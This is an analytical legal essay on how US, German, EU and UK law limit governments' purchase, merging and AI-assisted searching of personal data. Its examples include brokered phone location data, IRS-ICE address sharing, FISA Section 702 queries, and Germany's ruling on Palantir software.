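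Google's records also differ from a broker's because users consulted Location History as a diary, and nobody uses a broker's file that way. This difference probably matters less than it seems, because Carpenter never consulted his phone company's records either. It would matter more under Justice Gorsuch's property test, which relied on Chatrie's control over his data. But Gorsuch compared a company holding a user's data to a valet holding a car, and a valet has no right to sell the car. The case might then depend on whether the app's terms of service clearly gave the company permission to sell the data.

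Justice Alito, in dissent, read the majority's decision as requiring officers to get a warrant "every time they access *any* cell-phone location information from a third ...". Taken literally, that would cover purchases. But dissenters often describe a ruling more broadly than the majority would, and Alito was objecting to the ruling's reach, not defining it for later courts.

The critics have the stronger argument for phone location data. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* protect people from having the state reconstruct their movements, and that protection would make little sense if an agency could avoid it by buying the data. The argument is weaker for shopping or browsing records, because the Supreme Court has not yet held that police need a warrant to demand those.

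If the critics won, courts would have to decide whether the search happens when the government buys the data or when an officer queries it. No judge could approve a subscription to the movements of 250 million phones, because a warrant must be specific. A court could instead treat each query as a search, as the Fourth Circuit did with Baltimore's aerial photographs. Officers would then need a warrant to look up a phone or to outline a public square on a map and find the phones inside it. This approach would suit tools such as Locate X, in which the analyst searches data that a company may continue to hold.

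### Why the question rarely reaches a judge

Agencies had been buying brokered location data for years when Resch wrote in the summer of 2026, but no court appeared to have ruled directly on the practice. The main reason is probably that defendants do not find out about the purchases. Locate X's terms reportedly forbid customers from using its data as the basis for a warrant or citing it in court documents.

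An agent can still use the data as a lead. Suppose the tool shows a phone near a burglary and the agent works out whose it is. The agent might then interview neighbours, watch the suspect's house and build a case from that evidence. The prosecution's file need not mention the tool, so the defence has no reason to challenge it. Investigators call this parallel construction. In 2018, Human Rights Watch documented its use to hide other secret sources, but this does not show how often officers do it with brokered data.

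The secrecy can also hurt an innocent defendant. Prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the defence, which could include data placing the defendant's phone miles from the crime, but they may not disclose it if the police never tell them it exists. Resch advises defence lawyers to ask about products such as Locate X by name, especially when officers seem to have known where to look and the records don't explain how.

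### The 2024 framework

In 2024 the intelligence agencies got common rules for their purchases. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) sets extra requirements for "sensitive" data. A purchased dataset is sensitive if the agency knows or reasonably expects it to contain any of the following:

- a substantial volume of information that could identify Americans
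- more than a trivial amount of data about identifiable Americans' politics, religion, health, finances or similar matters
- more than a trivial amount of data on sensitive activities, such as a person's pattern of life or attendance at a peaceful assembly

The definition handles aggregation better than most case law does. Data counts as traceable to a person even if an analyst would have to combine it with other available information to identify that person, so removing names does not exempt a dataset from the rules. But public records are exempt, so a purchased copy of the protester's court file would not be sensitive, regardless of what a language model could find in it.

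Patel objects in Just Security that the framework fails to name even obvious categories such as location tracking. That is a little too harsh on the reissued text, which requires agencies to treat a phone's location "over an extended period of time" as identifying information if other data could reveal the phone's owner. But the limit to extended periods now looks dated, because it resembles the reasoning in *Carpenter* and the Supreme Court has since protected two hours of location data.

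Her complaint about discretion is more serious. Each agency decides what counts as a "substantial volume". Before buying sensitive data, it must consider its legal authority, the privacy risks and whether the data is worth them. The agency's head or a senior delegate must approve the purchase. The agency then decides whether it needs enhanced safeguards. The suggested ones include senior approval before anyone searches for a known American, and deletion of irrelevant results. But the text requires only "one or more measures" from a list that includes training, so an agency could apparently comply just by training its staff.

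The ODNI rules do forbid agencies to buy data to take action against someone "based solely on" that person's exercise of constitutional rights, but an official who wanted to investigate a protester could get around this by finding a second reason. CyberScoop's *Top spy official releases principles on intel agency use of info* reported that, when the framework came out, a prominent critic in Congress said it failed to address what kinds of information agencies can or cannot obtain. Patel adds that the framework does not consider how language models might weaken its safeguards. For example, limiting the number of analysts who may search a dataset protects people less if each analyst can have a model examine all of it.

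The framework has remained in use since the change of administration. The U.S. Space Force's *Headquarters Space Force Guidance Memorandum on Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2026), an order issued on 7 May, made compliance mandatory for the service's intelligence units and cited a version of the framework dated February 2025. It gave those units nine months to adopt their own policies, so some may not have them until early 2027, almost three years after the framework first appeared. In June 2026 the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's separate memorandum on AI in national security, but Patel still treated the framework as current in July.

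The bigger gap is that the framework does not bind ICE or CBP, because neither is part of the intelligence community. Yet these are the agencies whose purchases are best documented.

### The protester's Saturday

The weather app's log shows the protester's phone leaving home, spending the afternoon in the square and returning that night. What an official needs in order to see it depends on who the official works for and how they get it:

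| How the official gets the log | What the official needs |
|---|---|
| Demands it from the app's maker or a broker | Normally a warrant, after *Chatrie* |
| Buys it for ICE or CBP | No warrant, on the government's view, but the department's privacy policies apply |
| Buys it for an intelligence agency | No warrant, on the government's view, but the agency must assess and approve the purchase |
| Receives it from another intelligence agency | Appropriate safeguards, which need not match those of the agency that bought it |

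An intelligence agency would have to treat a large collection of such logs as sensitive, even if each covered only one day, because the logs would show who had attended a peaceful assembly. The U.S. Space Force goes further than the framework requires. It rates persistent location data from inside the United States "Extremely Sensitive", and staff need approval before they run a query. It also treats purchased social media posts as at least moderately sensitive if someone has linked the username to the author. That would cover the protester's forum posts once a model had identified her.

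An ICE officer with a phone location tool does not have to follow any of these rules. If the officer drew a shape around the square on a map and tracked her phone to her home, she would probably never find out, and would have nothing to take to a judge.

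## What limits searches of data the government already holds?

Once an agency has the protester's phone log, her tax return or an email it intercepted, officials may want to search it again for a new purpose. American courts rarely require them to get permission again. Most limits come from statutes and agencies' own rules, and several of the most important apply only when someone looks a person up by name.

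### Looking a second time

The Supreme Court has sometimes distinguished holding property from searching it. In *Riley v. California* (2014), it let police seize an arrested person's phone but generally required a warrant to search it. Lower courts have allowed more when officials have already examined the records. In *Boroian v. Mueller* (2010), the First Circuit held that the FBI could keep a man's DNA profile after his probation ended and continue comparing it with other samples, because matching a lawfully obtained profile was not a new search.

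The cases differ in how much the later search reveals. Each DNA comparison tests only whether the man left a particular sample, while a phone holds a great deal that the police didn't know when they took it. Language models make old government files more like the phone, because they can infer a person's politics or health from records an agency collected for another purpose. A new kind of analysis therefore seems to deserve more scrutiny than repeating an old one, but courts have not made this a general rule.

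### The Privacy Act of 1974

After Watergate, Congress passed the Privacy Act, which deals directly with government files. Its basic rule is that a federal agency may not disclose a person's record to anyone, including another agency, without that person's written consent.

The Privacy Act's ban on disclosing records without consent has a dozen exceptions. Staff may see their own agency's records if their work requires it, and another agency may get a record for law enforcement if that agency's head requests the specific part in writing. The broadest exception is for a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. To create a routine use, an agency must publish a notice and wait 30 days for comments, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. Courts have set some limits. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), the Third Circuit required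 a "meaningful degree of convergence" between the purpose of collecting a record and the purpose of disclosing it, so an agency cannot make a use compatible just by announcing it.

The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, which excludes most of the people ICE is looking for. Its consent rule also covers only records in a "system of records", from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name, number or other identifier. Most files that raised privacy concerns in 1974 fit that definition. An archive of forum posts that staff search by asking a model questions might not, even if the answers include many names.

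Another provision bars agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as by attending a rally. But it exempts records relevant to authorised law enforcement, and an agency that polices demonstrations will usually claim the exemption.

In 1988 Congress added rules on computer matching. Before agencies compare their files to see who qualifies for a benefit or owes the government money, they must sign a written agreement and get it approved by an internal board. They must normally also verify a match, and let the person contest it, before they stop a payment such as a housing benefit. The rules mainly cover benefits, debts and the federal payroll, so they don't give people a chance to dispute a match before ICE arrests them.

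People who sue over a breach of the Privacy Act often recover nothing. *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) arose after the Transportation Department gave the Social Security Administration a list of about 45,000 pilots, which Social Security compared with its disability files. The comparison exposed Stanmore Cooper, who had concealed his HIV infection from the aviation authorities. The Supreme Court held that even a wilful violation of the Act would entitle him only to compensation for financial losses. He had claimed only distress, which is probably the usual harm when agencies merge files.

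The Privacy Act also lets judges order an agency to show people their records or correct them, but it does not expressly let judges stop a disclosure. People challenging a disclosure therefore tend to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on unlawful agency action. Bloch-Wehba (2026) argues in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* that the Privacy Act urgently needs wider coverage and independent oversight.

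### Merging the files

In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to share unclassified data more freely. The stated purpose was to find waste and fraud. That spring a federal judge in Maryland restricted access to Social Security's personal records by the Department of Government Efficiency, the president's cost-cutting team, because the team had not shown that it needed them. In June 2025 the Supreme Court suspended the judge's order while the case continued, giving almost no reasons.

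Some of the addresses on ICE's ELITE map come from Medicaid files. In December 2025 a federal judge in California let immigration officials receive basic Medicaid details, such as addresses, from the states that had sued to stop the sharing. He reasoned that Congress had authorised the sharing of these details, but he temporarily blocked access to more sensitive data.

Tax records have much stronger protection. Section 6103 of the tax code makes them confidential unless a specific exception applies, and one exception covers criminal investigations unrelated to tax. In 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and ICE agreed on a procedure for using that exception. ICE then requested the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people.

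The IRS mostly searched for a matching name and taxpayer number. It did not compare the address ICE supplied with its own records. It required only a five- or nine-digit number that looked like a ZIP code, so an entry reading "Unknown Address" could be accepted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), the IRS disclosed 47,289 addresses to a single ICE employee.

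The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the practice in November 2025. Its *CTR v IRS Opinion* (2025) faults the IRS for abandoning its policy of strict confidentiality without explanation. Three months later, in a separate case, the D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to block the underlying agreement. It held that the IRS must hand over an address when it receives a valid request, and it declined to read a ban on bulk requests into the statute.

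On 8 September 2026 the same appeals court upheld the trial judge's order. This ruling concerned what the IRS did, so it is consistent with the court's earlier ruling, which concerned the agreement on paper. A valid request must include the taxpayer's address, and the IRS may send its answer only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation or proceeding. The IRS procedure did not ensure that either requirement was met. It is hard to see how one employee could be personally investigating 47,000 people, although the government had argued that an officer could be personally engaged in an investigation that begins with a high-level view of agency data.

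Judge Cornelia Pillard objected that software had gone through millions of records with no "individual review or any other means of ensuring compliance" (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*, Reuters). "Any other means" seems to allow automation that checks each request. ICE could have a language model draft all 1.28 million requests, using addresses bought from a data broker, but each case would still need an officer working on it. If officers spent only ten minutes on each person, the work would take about 107 of them a year. The rule makes searches take staff time, much as paper files once did, except that Congress chose this limit.

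The Washington order binds the IRS but not ICE, which is not a defendant in that case. In February a judge in Massachusetts separately barred ICE and its parent department from using the addresses they already had. The government appealed, and the First Circuit scheduled argument for 7 October 2026.

The D.C. Circuit also warned officials of "steep civil and criminal consequences" for wilful disclosures, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. These consequences are more serious than any in the Privacy Act. Tax law sets damages of at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure, even if the taxpayer lost no money, though it excuses good-faith misreadings of the law.

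The protester's tax return is therefore the best protected of her five records. No agency could use this exception just to learn who attended a lawful protest, because there would be no crime to investigate. If she were suspected of damaging a federal building, an officer on the case could get her address from the IRS, but would need a federal judge's order to see the return. The exception also would not let an agency match everyone's returns to the phones in the square.

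### The cousin in Berlin

Intercepted messages have separate rules. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the general procedures in classified orders, for up to a year at a time, but no judge approves each target. Agencies identify each target by a phone number or email address. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

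If the protester's cousin in Berlin is a Section 702 target, the government also collects the protester's emails to that cousin. The government calls this incidental collection and has refused to estimate how many Americans' messages it gathers this way. An FBI agent can then search the collected messages for the protester's name or email address and read the results without a warrant. Critics such as Scott call this a backdoor search, because the government could not have used Section 702 to target her directly.

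The surveillance court found "persistent and widespread" violations in the FBI's use of these queries, including searches for people arrested during protests and checks on political donors, Patel writes in Just Security. When Congress renewed the law in 2024, it made 56 changes that supporters present as an answer to such abuses, according to CyberScoop, and it put the FBI's internal approval procedures into the statute. The FBI's count of searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024. It then rose by about a third to 7,413 in 2025, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence described as a slight increase.

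### Is a query a search?

The main case on this question concerns Agron Hasbajrami, an Albanian citizen and permanent US resident living in Brooklyn. FBI agents arrested him at Kennedy airport in 2011, and he pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. Prosecutors told him only after his conviction that some of the evidence came from surveillance under Section 702.

In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the Second Circuit held that the government could lawfully collect an American resident's messages incidentally while targeting foreigners abroad. But it treated a later query of the stored data as "a separate Fourth Amendment event" that also had to be reasonable. The judges worried that if agents could search a vast store just on the chance of finding something about a particular person, a query would resemble a general warrant. They sent the case back to the trial court to establish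 what queries the agents had run.

In a ruling unsealed in January 2025, Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall held that the queries about Hasbajrami were searches and that the FBI should have had a warrant. But she refused to exclude the evidence, because the agents had relied in good faith on the rules of the time. Other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's decision, and the surveillance court has tended to ask whether the programme's rules are reasonable as a whole.

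The government argues that agents are only consulting files it already has, as a detective might reread an old case file. This is persuasive for many records, but less so for the messages, which the government could collect without a warrant because it was targeting foreigners abroad. That reason does not apply when an agent searches them for someone in Brooklyn. This objection would do little for the protester whose licence plate the police photographed, because they were recording every passing driver, including her.

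In *Hasbajrami* and the Fourth Circuit's decision on Baltimore's aerial photographs, the courts treated access to stored data as subject to the Constitution. These cases are the best authority for requiring fresh permission to search such data, but *Hasbajrami* concerned private messages and the Baltimore case concerned a record of a whole city's movements. Neither addresses a tax office or benefits agency that runs a new program over its own files.

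### The statute lapsed but the collection continued

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. Democrats had refused to back an extension after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence, Newsday reported. The House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, with 19 Republicans voting against it. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* instead blamed Republican leaders for not allowing votes on reforms.

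The surveillance court had already approved another year of collection in March, and the law's transition rules keep that approval in force until it expires. McDaniel (2026) explained for NPR in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that companies must therefore keep handing over messages. Collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

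The court's March opinion was still unpublished in early December, although the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked for its release in a letter read into the Congressional Record (2026). If the judges considered how agencies may use language models on this data, the public does not know what they decided.

If the approval expires and Congress does not act, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. With as many targets as in 2025, it would have to file about 960 applications a day, so most of the programme would presumably stop.

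Congress lost interest once it was clear that collection would continue. By July it had moved on to other priorities, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone* (2026). In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA asked for Section 702 to be restored, and a Republican senator described a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to renew it before the newly elected Congress sits because he expects "a very different 702" afterwards (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden opposes any renewal without major reforms, and he and other critics have long wanted to require warrants for searches about Americans. The matter was still unresolved in early December.

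According to a government figure reported by McDaniel, over 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on material from Section 702. That is a strong argument for collecting foreign targets' messages, but it is little help in judging the value of searching them for information about Americans without a warrant. Congress could restrict those searches without restricting the collection.

### A question that names nobody

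The rules on searching for Americans assume that an analyst types a name, an email address or some other identifier, which triggers extra restrictions and leaves a record that an auditor can check. But a language model matches on meaning, so it can find a person without anyone entering an identifier. Patel gives the example of an analyst who asks who is organising a protest. The model could return someone whose messages never contain the word "protest", such as a woman who told her cousin only that she was bringing the banners on Saturday.

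An agency could use an AI model to read every American's message in a database and still truthfully report that it had run no queries using Americans' names that year. The official statistics could therefore miss such a search entirely.

One limit would remain, because the procedures generally require even a query that names nobody to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or, for the FBI, evidence of a crime. A question about a purely domestic protest should fail that test, but one about foreign influence on American protests might pass, and the model would read the same emails to answer it.

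Minimization rules have similar weaknesses. Agencies are supposed to delete most information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official determines in writing that it serves a foreign intelligence need. A model can draft these justifications far faster than anyone can assess them. An official who approved 500 in an eight-hour day would have less than a minute for each. Analysts may also keep more material, hoping that a model will one day find a connection in it.

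Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and a reader who wants the name must request it and give a reason. An AI model could infer the name from the rest of the report, leaving no request to log. Wen and Li's results with name-masking software suggest that such labels may not hide identities well, although they studied interviews about work, not intelligence reports.

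Whether Patel's concern about missing paper trails proves justified depends on how agencies build their systems. Software can log every document a model opens, which no one can do for a human reader. A model could also improve minimization by finding Americans' irrelevant messages and deleting them before an analyst sees them. But agencies would have to choose to use the technology that way, and the existing rules give them little reason to.

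It is also unclear how *Hasbajrami* would apply to a query that names nobody, because Judge DeArcy Hall was considering queries about one man. If a court decided that the government had searched only the people a model returned in its results, everyone else whose messages the model had scanned would have no claim.

### Collection with no court at all

Agencies also collect communications overseas without court supervision under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981. Unlike Section 702, which requires a specific target, the order permits bulk collection. Under a programme called SOMALGET, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and stored the recordings for 30 days. An American on holiday there who rang a doctor at home could have been recorded.

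Patel thinks agencies almost certainly gather far more under the order than under Section 702. The retention and masking rules are broadly similar to Section 702's but generally weaker. FBI staff who search this data for information about Americans have no specific query rules to follow and need only a "valid purpose" that complies with the law. The executive branch writes these rules and checks its own compliance.

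Letting Section 702 expire could shift some surveillance to legal authorities with less oversight. In June, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Without a statute, a president would probably struggle to compel American companies to cooperate, but agencies would not need those companies for messages they can intercept abroad.

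### Memorandum 11

A week before Section 702 lapsed, Trump issued a policy on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly. It forbids using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and requires agencies to respect the Constitution and the laws on Americans' privacy. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses this language as lip service.

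The surveillance clause adds very little, because it prohibits only surveillance that was already unlawful. If an agency's lawyers believe the law allows it to buy phone logs, or to have a model read intercepted emails to answer a question that names nobody, the clause does not stop the agency. Agency heads are responsible for compliance, but the memorandum does not give anyone a right to sue.

Any detailed limits would have to come from a separate governance policy. The memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue one that follows the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. It set the same deadline for a classified annex and did not require anyone to publish the policy itself. Patel expected the replacement for the Biden administration's framework to include risk and impact assessments, but she noted that even the Biden version had not addressed how language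 models affect the rules on queries, masking and retention.

The memorandum also required the defence and intelligence agencies to begin sharing AI data and models across their separate secure networks within 120 days. If the shared data includes intercepted messages, an analyst at one agency could query a model that draws on messages another agency collected, possibly under different rules.

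## How do European and British law treat automated analysis?

European judges can ask a government to justify every stage of its handling of personal data. Storing a record, merging it with others and analysing the result with software may each interfere with a person's rights, even if officials collected the record lawfully. Each interference must have a basis in law and be proportionate to its purpose. American judges mostly examine how officials got the data.

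DNA records show the difference. In *Boroian*, the American court let the FBI go on using a former probationer's profile. Two years earlier the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, whose rulings bind Britain as well as the EU's members, had decided *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008). English police had kept the DNA and fingerprints of an 11-year-old acquitted of attempted robbery and of a man whose harassment case prosecutors had dropped. The judges held that merely storing such data interferes with private life, whether or not anyone uses it, and that keeping it in these cases was unlawful. (Boroian had been convicted, so he might have lost in Strasbourg too.)

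### Palantir in Hesse

The leading judgment on police software is *Automated data analysis* (2023), in which Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, reviewed one law from Hesse and one from Hamburg. Hesse had bought Palantir's Gotham software in 2017 and passed a law to cover it in 2018. Hamburg had copied most of that law but never used its version.

In Hesse, Gotham drew automatically on three police databases. One held everyday case files, including accident reports and the names of witnesses and people who had made complaints. Officers could also add phone records and the contents of seized phones. By December 2022, 2,099 people had access, and the police were using the software in about 14,000 cases a year. In about 12,000 of them, the police aimed to prevent crimes before any specific danger had arisen.

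Hesse argued that warning signs went unnoticed because its data was spread across separate databases. It cited the murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU, which had shown how poorly German authorities shared information. The judges accepted that finding such signs was a legitimate aim and that software could do it better than officers working by hand.

German law already restricted the reuse of police data through purpose limitation, the rule that data gathered for one purpose may not be freely used for another. Police may use an old record as a lead within the same task. Officials may use the data for a new purpose only if the constitution would allow them to collect it again for that purpose by equally intrusive means. For example, police could not use a recording from a bugged home to investigate shoplifting.

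The judges thought this rule might be too weak for software. It dates from a time when people did most of the reviewing and linking, so the police could learn only as much as those people had time to find. Automated analysis is designed to remove that limit. The constitutional court had essentially adopted the argument about practical obscurity. Software that joins files can produce knowledge that no single file contained, such as a profile of someone's movements and relationships, and can cast suspicion on people who had nothing to do with a crime. The judges therefore treated analysis as a separate interference that needs its own justification, beyond the one for collecting the data.

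### How much danger justifies how much analysis

The seriousness of the interference depends mainly on the data and the method. It increases with the amount of data and the number of bystanders in it, and excluding biometric data or social media posts can reduce it. Checking a known name against a list is a minor interference. Using software to look for statistical patterns without starting from a known fact or person is more serious, and it is more serious still if the software rates how dangerous someone is. American query rules are almost the reverse, because their special restrictions don't apply to a query that names nobody.

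The judges matched these degrees of interference to different conditions:

| What the law lets the analysis do | When police may use it |
|---|---|
| Seriously intrude, for example by building detailed profiles from broad data | To protect life, liberty, state security or something comparable from an identifiable danger |
| Intrude less, because the law limits data and methods | Against an identifiable danger to interests of considerable weight, or earlier if the most important interests are at stake |
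| Reveal no more than officers could realistically have found by hand, only more slowly | Ordinary purpose limitation may be enough |

A danger is identifiable if specific facts, rather than general experience of crime alone, indicate what kind of incident may happen within a foreseeable time and who is likely to be involved.

The last row of the table resembles Bankston and Soltani's cost test, but it measures what officials learn instead of what they spend. By that measure, officials learn nothing extra from finding the protester's court file in a second, but they do learn more from listing every tenant in the county who mentioned an illness.

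A statute that lets police use automated analysis before there is an identifiable danger must limit the data and methods and explicitly rule out self-learning systems. In other cases, police may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards. The judges worried that software might develop its own criteria and that nobody could check the results. A language model whose settings stay fixed while police use it would largely avoid the first problem, but not the second.

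The judges also assessed the two laws by what they permitted, even though police had not used all their powers and the technology of the day could not do everything the laws allowed. This approach is sensible when AI is improving quickly, because a vague power written for the software of 2018 would also cover the models of 2026.

The judges found both laws unconstitutional because the laws allowed almost unlimited analysis without requiring an identifiable danger. They struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own. They ruled only on preventive analysis because the complainants had not properly challenged the power to use the software against an existing danger.

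### The new German police laws

According to Bäuerle's *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (2026), the German court had likewise required corrections without banning the tool in question in nearly three dozen earlier rulings on security agencies' data powers. Bäuerle also describes a wave of federal and state legislation since 2023. Baden-Württemberg's government, for instance, proposed a platform to combine police data that had been kept separate (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *Gesetz zur Einführung einer automatisierten Datenanalyse und zur Änderung weiterer polizeirechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2025). Two opposition parties have asked Berlin's constitutional court to review the city's new police law, according to *Schlagwort*, the news site netzpolitik.org's running file on the subject.

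The court explained in detail how legislators could make analysis less intrusive, above all by choosing which databases to include, but Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find that the new laws make little use of this advice. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that permanently merging the files of suspects, victims and witnesses is itself a serious interference, even before anyone runs an analysis. He also argues that the laws are unconstitutional because they set no time limits or thresholds for storing data in the merged pool.

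The court has not yet ruled on these objections. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil liberties group behind the original complaints, challenged Hesse's amended law in June 2024 and a Bavarian law in July 2025. Both cases were pending when GFF compiled its *Information and resources on automated data analysis*. In February 2026, the court declined to hear a third complaint, against North Rhine-Westphalia, after the state had extensively amended its law, and police there may still use Gotham.

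The federal government wants similar powers. In July 2026 the Bundestag, the federal parliament, voted to let the federal police use live face recognition (taz, *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*, 2026), but the police law needed a second vote in September to reach the required majority (n-tv, *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse*, 2026). Separate bills would allow large-scale data analysis and searches for faces on the internet. At a parliamentary hearing on 21 September, experts' views ranged from approval to complete rejection (Bundestag, *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse*, 2026), and some called the bills unconstitutional (Köver, *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, 2026). The analysis powers were still only planned on 20 October (Bundestag, *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, 2026).

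### Screening airline passengers

The EU has required mass analysis of airline booking data since 2016. Under its passenger-record directive, airlines send this data, including names and payment details, to a police unit in each country. The unit checks everyone flying into or out of the EU against databases and against criteria meant to pick out terrorists and serious criminals.

A Belgian human rights group challenged the system. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) upheld the directive in 2022 but interpreted its powers as limited to what is "strictly necessary", according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). Countries may screen all flights within the EU only if they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise, they must select particular routes or airports and have reasons for choosing them. Police may compare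 passengers only with databases of people or objects that are wanted or under alert, according to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the case.

The directive requires criteria set in advance, and the CJEU concluded that this rules out machine learning "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process". A person must also check every match before the unit passes it on. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) notes that an explainable learning system that allowed human intervention might comply.

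The judges knew that the system made many mistakes, noting that in 2018 and 2019 human reviewers had rejected at least five of every six people it flagged. They saw human review as the remedy, but it does not solve the problem of searching for very rare offenders among many passengers. Wernick and colleagues cite an estimate that the system would wrongly flag 500,000 people a year in the EU even if it were 99.9% accurate. The estimate assumes that accuracy because the real figure is secret.

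They also asked 1,550 Finns how many false alarms they would accept for the sake of safety. The answers implied a tolerable false-positive rate of 14.7% for air travel and 9.7% for sea travel. The estimate of 500,000 mistakes implies about 500 million passengers, so a rate of 14.7% would flag more than 70 million innocent people a year.

Wernick and colleagues suggest that Finns may be unusually trusting of their authorities, or that people find it hard to take account of privacy harms to others. The survey is therefore some evidence that the public would tolerate such screening, but weak evidence that the screening is proportionate, since accepting a one-in-seven chance of a brief check does not necessarily mean accepting 70 million checks.

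### Interception in bulk

EU law largely leaves intelligence agencies to national governments, but the European Convention on Human Rights applies to what the agencies do. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), campaign groups and journalists challenged the bulk interception that Edward Snowden had revealed. The European Court of Human Rights did not forbid bulk interception, but it required "end-to-end" safeguards. The court divided the process into four stages: the initial interception, the use of search terms, the reading of selected messages, and the storage and sharing of the results. It held that the interference with privacy grows at each stage.

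An authority independent of the government must approve the operation at the outset, and independent bodies must supervise it and review it afterwards. Britain's old system broke the Convention because a minister alone issued the warrants, the applications did not state the categories of search terms, and analysts could use terms linked to a particular person without prior internal approval. By the time of the ruling, Britain had replaced that system with one in which a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must also approve the warrants.

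Language models fit awkwardly into these four stages. The judges assumed that search terms would discard most messages before an analyst read the rest, and they considered the early, automated stages the least intrusive. A model that reads every message and writes summaries does the analyst's work in those early stages, where the safeguards are lightest. The rule on terms linked to a person has the same gap as the American query rules. Listing the categories of search terms in advance would help only if the judge who approves them understood what a model can do with an open-ended question.

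### Is a public post private in Britain?

Britain has gone further than most countries in making rules for public data. Its intelligence agencies normally need a warrant from a minister, approved by a judicial commissioner, to keep or examine a bulk personal dataset. This applies however they obtained the data, so they could not avoid the requirement by buying a weather app's location logs, whereas American agencies say they can buy such data without a warrant.

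The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 created a lighter procedure for datasets in which people have "low or no" reasonable expectation of privacy. The head of the agency, or an official acting for the head, can authorise one of these. A judicial commissioner must approve the decision unless the dataset belongs to a category that a commissioner has already approved. To decide whether a dataset qualifies, the agency must consider all the circumstances, in particular:

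- the nature of the data
- how far the people concerned made it public or agreed to its publication
- whether an editor, or someone following professional standards, controlled what was published
- how widely known the data is
- how far others have already used it in public

An agency could plausibly argue that an archive containing the protester's forum posts qualifies, especially if most of it concerns football and recipes. She published the posts herself, and AI companies may already have trained models on the forum. But no editor reviewed the posts, few people know about them, and some reveal her politics and perhaps her health. If a commissioner had approved a category broad enough to cover public forums, no judge would review this archive individually before the agency used it.

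The answer is less certain because she used a pseudonym. She published her opinions but not her real name, which a model adds when it identifies her. The statutory test applies to the data in the dataset, not separately to what software could infer from it. Once the agency stored her real name beside her opinions, it would be hard to argue that she had little expectation of privacy in the combined record. The enlarged file should then need the ordinary warrant, but the agency itself would have to notice the change.

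In a 2008 case about secret searches of computers, Germany's constitutional court held that officials may generally read what anyone can see on the internet without interfering with rights, but that deliberately compiling such material, storing it and analysing it with other data can be an interference. Under this test, an officer could read the protester's posts freely but would need a legal basis to build a file from them. The German test suits AI better than the British one because it depends on what the agency does with the posts, which is where the harm now arises.

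Photographs are even harder to treat as voluntarily exposed. Criticising the German bills on face searches, GFF (2026) points out that people have limited control over whether others post pictures of them. It argues that comparing a suspect's face with everyone's online photographs interferes with the rights of potentially everybody, including those whose faces do not match.

### What the AI Act bans

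The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems as well as the data they use. Since February 2025 it has banned anyone from building a face recognition database by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. It also bans authorities from using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits, and from using biometric data such as faces to infer a person's politics, religion or sexual orientation. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. They also need a national law that allows it and, except in emergencies, prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.

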